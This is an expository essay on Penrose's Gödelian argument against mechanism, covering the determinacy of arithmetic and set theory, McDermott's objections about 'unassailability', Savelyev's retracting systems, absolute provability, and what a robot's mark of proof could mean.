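If A accepts "PA is consistent" and B accepts "PA is inconsistent", they can't both be right about their own numbers. Tim Button and Sean Walsh call this "intolerance". But as *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) explains, an internal theorem does not show that the axioms pick out a unique structure. Someone outside the conversation could interpret both robots' words in the same nonstandard model, and the proof would still be correct there. In *Structure and Categoricity* (2015), Button and Walsh ask how such a theorem could establish anything about truth when it doesn't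 mention sentences.

None of these replies refutes a determined sceptic, but the sceptic's position is also hard to state. Button and Smith point out that to describe the nonstandard models, the sceptic has to use some mathematics and take its meaning for granted. The sceptic could instead ask how others refer to the ordinary numbers. That is a fair question, but it applies to abstract objects generally and has little to do with nonstandard models.

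A designer has a further reason to reject the doubt that P-sentences are determinate. A proof is a finite series of steps, so if "finite" were indeterminate, "provable" would be too. "This program never puts a ☆ on '0 = 1'" is itself a P-sentence, so anyone who has this doubt must also doubt that the procedural meaning settles which sentences a program will leave unmarked. Switching from truth to derivability would therefore not avoid the problem, though this argument doesn't explain how we come to mean the ordinary numbers.

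### From arithmetic to large cardinals

If "finite" is determinate, so is the range of ordinary numbers, and on the classical view every sentence of arithmetic is then true or false. The question is harder to settle for sentences about sets. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. Nautilus' *How a Hypothesis Can Be Neither True Nor False* recounts that Gödel showed in 1940 that it can't be disproved, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it can't be proved. Both results concern the standard axioms of set theory and assume that these are consistent.

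A model in which "PA is consistent" is false has to contain extra numbers, which gives us a reason to call it unintended. That reason doesn't help with the continuum hypothesis, because if set theory has models with only the ordinary numbers, the hypothesis is true in some of them and false in others. Second-order axioms for set theory would settle the question, but only if "every set of whole numbers" already has a definite meaning.

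Feferman thought one may well agree that questions about the whole numbers have determinate answers, but he found the supposed totality of arbitrary sets of whole numbers "highly problematic". He quoted a 1933 lecture in which Gödel said that the axioms of set theory presuppose a Platonism that "cannot satisfy any critical mind". Gödel later became one of the best-known defenders of that Platonism. Penrose's doubts began with very large sets. Putnam imagined extraterrestrial mathematicians who reject the axiom of choice, and thought it would be wrong to say that they had simply made a mistake.

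The set theorist Joel David Hamkins, a prominent pluralist, holds that there are many equally real universes of sets, and that mathematicians have already settled the continuum hypothesis by learning how it holds in some universes and fails in others. He extends this pluralism to arithmetic, proposing that the whole numbers of any universe look nonstandard from some other universe.

Large cardinal axioms assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. These axioms settle many questions that ZFC leaves open, though the ones now known don't settle the continuum hypothesis. They also affect P-sentences, as Penrose allowed. For example, if there is an inaccessible cardinal, one of the smaller kinds, then ZFC is consistent. By contrast, adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems of arithmetic.

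Suppose two robots that reason in ZFC treat questions about sets as matters of convention. If one adopts the continuum hypothesis and the other its negation, they will still put ☆s on the same sentences of arithmetic. If one adopts the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists, it will also put a ☆ on "ZFC is consistent", and the other may not. If P-sentences are absolute, no convention can make that ☆ correct, so the robot would need grounds for believing that its new axiom does not lead to a contradiction.

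### What designers can ask for

The table sets out what a ☆ could safely mean on each view.

| View | On a P-sentence | On a statement about arbitrary infinite sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's later Platonism | true | true |
| Penrose | true | true, except where the existence of very large sets is conventional |
| Feferman | true | derivable from stated axioms |
| Hamkins | true in a specified universe, or in all of them | true in a specified universe, or in all of them |
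| Putnam | verified by the best methods available | verified, given the axioms the community accepts |
| Doubt about "finite" | the program does not halt within a stated number of steps | derivable from stated axioms, with the proof supplied |

A designer who doesn't want to choose between these views can have the robot mark "ZFC proves S" instead of S whenever S is about arbitrary sets. "ZFC proves S" means that a search for a proof of S in ZFC halts. Once the robot has produced an actual proof, "ZFC proves S" is true on every view in the table, and even in the nonstandard models.

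This restriction would have little effect on science if Feferman was right that science needs little set theory. He reported that all scientifically applicable mathematics appears to fit into a system that proof theorists can reduce to Peano arithmetic.

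## Whether unassailability is more than confidence

If every P-sentence is determinately true or false, as Penrose thought, then whether a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture ever halts does not depend on anyone's opinion. But whether an argument that the search never halts is unassailable might depend on who reads the argument, what they already accept and how long they spend looking for mistakes.

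The psychologist Bernard Baars, who also reviewed *Shadows of the Mind*, wrote, "I do not believe in the absolute nature of mathematical thought". Penrose quoted the remark in his reply and warned that anyone who attacks idealised mathematical reasoning attacks the basis of mathematics. But Baars's remark is about thought, and someone can accept that each P-sentence is true or false while doubting that there is one ideal way to find out which.

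Penrose had no objection to several ideal notions of proof, provided they never contradict each other about P-sentences. Still, one such notion might establish that ZFC is consistent while another leaves the question open. If ZFC is consistent, that is true whichever notion we use, but it would be unassailable under only one of them.

McDermott objected that Penrose wants unassailability "to be both informal and guaranteed accurate", and he couldn't see how it could be both. He noted that Penrose asks whether our unassailable beliefs could plausibly rest on an unsound system, as if they rested on some system. Since that system can't be formal, McDermott concluded that unassailability is just a subjective feeling. Penrose replied that McDermott's failure to see how it could be both was "the whole point", and was right if "formalise" means finding something a computer could check.

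McDermott and Penrose agree that no computable standard captures unassailability. McDermott thinks this leaves only a feeling of certainty, while Penrose thinks it leaves a real standard that people can perceive but no program can apply. Penrose's view needs an account of that standard, and there are at least four candidates.

### Provable in a fixed system

The most exact proposal is that a statement is unassailable if some chosen formal system F proves it. But anyone who is sure that F's rules are sound can be just as sure of its Gödel sentence G(F), which F cannot prove. For that person, the definition leaves out a statement as secure as F itself.

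McDermott took Gödel to have proved that no formal theory can contain everything unassailable. This is a little too strong, because Gödel pointed out that a formal system might match what is unassailable without anyone being able to recognise it as sound. Such a system would still be useless as a definition, because someone who came across it couldn't tell that everything it proves is unassailable.

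A designer can still use "provable in F" for ☆, but it isn't what Penrose meant by "unassailable".

### Accepted after long scrutiny

McDermott offered Kempe's proof as a counterexample to the idea that a claim becomes unassailable once mathematicians have examined it for long enough. He described the mathematical community as in a state of contradiction until Heawood exposed the flaw in 1890. Mathematicians accepted that Kempe's recolouring method worked on every map, but they also accepted the elementary steps that anyone could have used to show that it fails on Heawood's map. Nobody noticed the conflict because nobody had tried such a map. McDermott saw no reason to think any other period was free of such contradictions.

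Frege's error was in one of his basic laws, so a referee could have approved every line of his derivations and still missed the contradiction. Kempe, by contrast, misapplied methods that mathematicians still trust, and a more careful referee could have caught him. Penrose wanted to set aside the "slips" that people make while reasoning within a consistent overall scheme. That excludes Kempe's error but not Frege's, because Frege's overall scheme was inconsistent.

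Penrose attributed the episode to excessive boldness at the end of the nineteenth century. McDermott, who admitted that he was caricaturing, took this to mean that Frege knew deep down that his system was not unassailable. Frege gave that reading some support when he wrote, after Russell's letter, that he had never hidden from himself that the law at fault was less self-evident than the others. But he had still published it as a law of logic. If a slightly weaker feeling of self-evidence disqualifies a law, we need to know how strong the feeling has to be, and unassailability is again defined by confidence.

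A longer waiting period would be of limited help. McDermott described a dispute in the *Mathematical Intelligencer* in which one mathematician called another's published proof inadequate because it treated certain intermediate claims as obvious. The two didn't disagree about logic. A community could suspend the ☆ during such a dispute, but many gaps never start one, and the number of years without an objection depends partly on how many people have read the proof.

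Penrose answered that errors like these can be corrected and do not count against the existence of an ideal. McDermott agreed that mathematicians keep correcting themselves, but he used this to argue against the picture of a machine that reaches a certified conclusion, prints it and switches itself off. His example was the 1960 paper by Kaplan and Montague on the surprise examination. They first found one form of the puzzle harmless, then kept analysing it until they found versions that were paradoxical. A system that can revise its conclusions seems closer to what mathematicians do.

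### Marked and never withdrawn

If correction is what matters, we could say that a statement is unassailable when a robot marks it at some point and never afterwards withdraws the mark. For P-sentences, a very simple program meets this standard perfectly:

1. The program goes through all computations, taking up a few new ones each day. It puts a ☆ on "this computation never halts" for each new one, as a guess.
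2. Every day it also runs each computation it has taken up for one more step.
3. If a computation halts, the program withdraws the ☆ for good.

A computation's ☆ eventually disappears if the computation halts and stays otherwise, so the permanent marks are on exactly the true P-sentences. Penrose's system B asserts the same sentences but needs an imaginary oracle, whereas this is an ordinary program.

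The program doesn't conflict with Turing's argument, because it never identifies which marks are permanent. The search for a counterexample to Pólya's conjecture, for example, would keep its ☆ through more than 900 million numbers before losing it. Until then, nothing would distinguish this ☆ from one on a true P-sentence. No one could improve the program so that it eventually labelled the ☆ as final on every true P-sentence and no others, because those labels would provide a list of the true P-sentences, and no program can produce such a list.

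*Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems* (Savelyev, 2022) gives a general definition of systems that can retract statements. A machine prints statements, each with a plus or a minus, and may print the same statement many times. A statement is stable if the machine at some point gives it a plus and never gives it a minus afterwards. Its sign may have changed any number of times before that.

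Penrose asked how mathematicians could seem to have access to a non-computational ideal if they were only computational themselves. The guessing program partly answers this by showing that a computation can settle on a set that no program can list. It corrects all of its errors, yet it has no insight, since it marks every P-sentence it encounters until something refutes it. So correctability in principle is too weak for what Penrose wanted. He also held that mathematicians can normally tell, given enough time, whether an argument is correct, whereas the guessing program can never confirm that a true P-sentence is true.

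For other kinds of statement, even a permanent mark may be inaccurate. A false ☆ on "a search for a contradiction in PA eventually succeeds" could stay forever, because no amount of searching refutes it. A robot that stopped checking its old work would also never withdraw a mark.

### What systems that retract still miss

Allowing a system to retract statements does not make it complete. Savelyev proved that if all the stable statements of such a system are true, they omit some true sentence of arithmetic, and he showed how to construct one from the system's program. He builds the sentence directly from Turing machines, but the idea is easiest to see with a self-referential sentence. Let W be the program, and let S be equivalent to "after any day on which W marks S, there is a later day on which W withdraws it".

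1. Suppose that W marks S on some day and never withdraws it afterwards. Then S is false.
2. But S would be one of W's stable statements, and those are all true. So this can't happen.
3. Therefore W never settles on S, which means that S is true.

S has the form "for every day of one sort there is a later day of another sort", so it isn't a P-sentence. The guessing program can therefore be right in the end about every P-sentence without contradicting the theorem.

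Savelyev also proved a version that doesn't assume the stable statements are true. It requires them to include PA and to be 1-consistent, which rules out systems such as N (PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent). A system that meets these conditions can't prove its own 1-consistency. Plain consistency would not be enough for this theorem. Savelyev notes that some retracting programs settle on a consistent set that includes PA and answers every question of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, some of those answers must be false. A robot that kept revising its ☆s could therefore settle on consistent answers to every question of arithmetic, some of them false.

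Savelyev applies the theorem to humanity's mathematical output, where a statement has a plus while most people accept it. If the physical processes behind that output are computable, the permanent consensus is the stable output of some program. If that consensus also includes PA, either it isn't 1-consistent or it never includes some arithmetical truth. Savelyev finds it inconceivable that the permanent consensus would fail to be 1-consistent, because human knowledge appears to converge on truth. That assumption is optimistic, since a community could settle permanently on a consistent set of statements and still be wrong about some of them.

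### Absolutely provable

Another way to idealise mathematicians, besides permanent consensus, is Gödel's notion of absolute provability, which covers any means of proof open to an idealised mathematician. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* explains why this notion is attractive. PA can't prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, can prove that PA is consistent. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and the pattern continues through stronger systems up into set theory. The paper also gives Fermat's last theorem as an example of something mathematicians know without knowing whether PA proves it.

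John Myhill defended the notion in 1960, using Gödel's theorem. He argued that any correct formal system containing arithmetic is unable to carry out some correct inferences, so being correct must be different from being allowed by a particular system. This is persuasive about each system taken separately, but it doesn't show that one notion covers all correct inferences. In the same way, the fact that every whole number has a larger one doesn't show that some whole number is larger than all the others.

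Logicians have since written axioms for absolute provability instead of defining it. These axioms are much like the conditions on a knowing machine. The paper on the anti-mechanist argument adds that there is little agreement about which axioms are right, and that no unambiguous formal definition is known.

It also quotes a definition by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A mathematical hypothesis is absolutely decidable if it or its negation "can in principle be known by a normal mathematical process". Because only truths can be known, this standard guarantees truth. The words "in principle" and "normal" cause most of the difficulty. If "in principle" covers only people like us with more time and paper, the limits of proof depend partly on facts about human brains. If it covers any possible creature that might find a true axiom obvious, and be reliably right about it, then perhaps every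 mathematical truth is absolutely provable. Penrose needs a reading between these two, which the definition doesn't specify.

Koellner, who has done more than most to make the notion precise, also doubts it. Everyone in the debate assumes that the absolutely provable statements are those an idealised human mind could produce, but he says the notions are too indefinite for anything like a proof of this assumption. He is sceptical of the terms of the debate, and compares taking part in it to entering Kafka's castle, where one accepts an implausible scenario and everything after that proceeds rationally.

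Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, is harsher. He argues that the claims in this debate use "extremely vague concepts" and are therefore either practically meaningless or obviously false. He applies this criticism to every interesting version of Gödel's disjunction, which most logicians accept.

A notion can be vague and still have value. "Computable" was vague until the 1930s, when Turing gave an analysis that almost everyone accepts. Part of the reason is that all attempts so far to define an abstract machine have produced equivalent concepts, as Stanisław Krajewski observes in *Humans, Machines, and Gödel*, a 2020 issue of Studia Semiotyczne on these arguments. Nothing comparable has happened with absolute provability. In his preface to the same issue, Roman Kossak writes that logicians have a precise definition of provability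 in a formal system, but that the question of what is knowable is vague.

Savelyev adds a complication to using absolute provability in arguments about machines. Suppose an idealised mathematician has unlimited time to correct her mistakes. Even if her brain works like a computer, the statements she settles on may form a set that no program can list, as the guessing program's permanent marks do. The non-computability would then come from the idealisation, so we could infer nothing about her brain from the fact that she goes beyond every formal system.

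### Correcting errors by a vote

Penrose also tried to get accurate ☆s from robots that are occasionally wrong. He assumed that mistaken ☆s are at least partly due to chance, so he let the simulated robots vote on each ☆.

Majority voting works extremely well if the robots' mistakes are independent. Suppose each of 101 robots has a 1% chance of being wrong about a given statement. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 of them are wrong at once, and the probability of that is less than one in 10⁷⁰.

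But "at least partly due to chance" is a much weaker condition than independence. Suppose chance determines whether a robot comes across Kempe's argument, but every robot that does finds it convincing. If most robots come across it, most will vote for the false claim that his method always works, and adding more robots would make that result more certain.

McDermott had other worries about the vote. Some robots might love category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, while others couldn't stand it, and it is unclear how anyone would get the second group to work on its problems. If the simulation included teachers and colleagues, he thought, the computer would end up simulating billions of copies of the universe. The operators would then have to find the mathematicians in each copy and make sure that they used the ☆ as intended. Even if each community believed that it was reliable,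 it wouldn't follow that the whole collection of simulated universes believed anything.

### Why a finite number is enough

In case a few false ☆s survived the vote, Penrose argued that only a finite number of short P-sentences mattered. At first sight, though, it seems that a finite set of questions can't cause trouble for a computer. For any length c, a program containing a table of the answers would answer every halting question up to that length correctly.

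In his reconstruction of Penrose's argument, McDermott calls a procedure T(c)-reliable if, for problems of any length c, every answer that survives checking until a time limit T(c) is true. A short program must be able to calculate the limit from c. For mathematicians, he suggested a limit of ten years per character, or even 100 to the power c.

The collector is the program that runs such a procedure on every problem up to length c. It never halts on its own code, and the procedure misses this truth. The argument works only if the problem of whether the collector halts on its own code is no longer than c.

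Suppose the collector's text is 10,000 characters long, not counting the number c. If c is 30,000, writing it adds five characters. The question "does the collector halt on its own code?" contains the collector's text twice, once as the program and once as its input, for a total of 20,010 characters. That is under the limit of 30,000, so the procedure has missed a truth it was supposed to cover.

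The table of answers escapes because of its size. If the procedure is a table, the collector has to contain it, which makes the collector so long that the question about it is too long to be in the table. Each procedure has its own missing truth, and larger procedures can have longer ones. Penrose also argued, in a reply to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, that whoever draws up a list of correct answers needs some reliable way of judging what is true, so the list doesn't explain where the judgement comes from.

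The guessing program eventually answers every question about P-sentences correctly, so it must break one of McDermott's conditions, and it breaks the time limit. Suppose someone could calculate, from the length of a computation's code, a day by which every false ☆ would be gone. They could then find out whether any given computation halts by waiting until that day and checking which marks were left. Turing proved that no program can do this for every computation. Mathematicians may be like the guessing program. If so, their errors would all disappear eventually, but no time limit that anyone could calculate would be long enough.

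### Whether people can supply the missing truth

McDermott doubted whether people could supply the missing truth, since they would need a program for a whole community of mathematicians and a proof that the program was reliable. A CD-ROM with a program simulating Gauss would not be enough, because it would contain only one mathematician.

The program would also have to match the real community. McDermott pointed out that arbitrarily small physical differences might separate a universe in which mathematicians are reliable from one in which they aren't. He conjectured that nobody could ever rule out that both the program and the real mathematicians are unreliable. Unless someone can rule that out, nobody is entitled to assert the missing truth.

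Penrose thought the computerised Gauss had very little to do with his argument. He argued that robots that guaranteed their own standard of proof and understood Gödel's theorem could escape it only by making errors, and that anyone who used errors as an objection still had to explain the "conspiracy" that kept computers from removing them.

The guessing program suggests that no conspiracy is necessary. It marks finitely many computations whose code is up to c characters long, and each false mark disappears on some day, so there is a day D by which all the false marks are gone. Keeping only the marks that survive until day D is then a perfect filter for these computations. But D grows faster than anything a program can calculate from c, and even specifying a late enough day takes roughly c characters. A collector that contained the specification would therefore be too long for the question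 about it to fall within the limit, and the contradiction would not arise.

Penrose's robots would be far more careful than the guessing program. Their few errors might disappear quickly and on a predictable schedule, but someone would have to show that. McDermott's version proves that if the robots were reliable on a schedule they could calculate, they would miss a truth. They could supply that truth only if they knew they were reliable.

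### What each standard offers a designer

A designer who wants ☆ to mean "unassailable" has to replace that word with a more definite standard. The table includes survival until a deadline because the filtering argument uses that standard.

| A statement gets ☆ if | Can anyone confirm that it meets the standard? | Can it meet the standard and be false? |
|---|---|---|
| F proves it | yes, by checking a proof | yes, if F is unsound |
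| Mathematicians have accepted it for a hundred years | yes, after the hundred years | yes |
| The robots still agree on it at a fixed deadline | yes, at the deadline | yes, unless the robots are reliable on that schedule |
| The guessing program marks it and never withdraws the mark | not from the marks alone; only a withdrawal is conclusive | no |
| It is absolutely provable | only by finding a proof | no, by definition |

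A machine can apply the first three standards, but each can let a falsehood through. The last two let none through, but neither gives a machine a general way to decide when to print the ☆. A designer could partly combine them by having a robot mark what F proves and withdraw a mark when a test refutes the sentence. Users could then check the reason for each ☆, and any false P-sentences would eventually lose their marks. The robot still couldn't certify, for every true P-sentence, that its mark was final.

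There is no test for absolute provability, so even if it is the better ideal, the evidence for it in practice is always a particular proof that somebody has checked. For example, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, reviewers found a gap in it, and he and Richard Taylor repaired the gap the following year. Mathematicians are confident that the theorem is absolutely provable because experts have examined the repaired proof and found nothing wrong. A robot that put a ☆ on the theorem for that reason would be using the same standard by which mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof in 1879, though with much better evidence.
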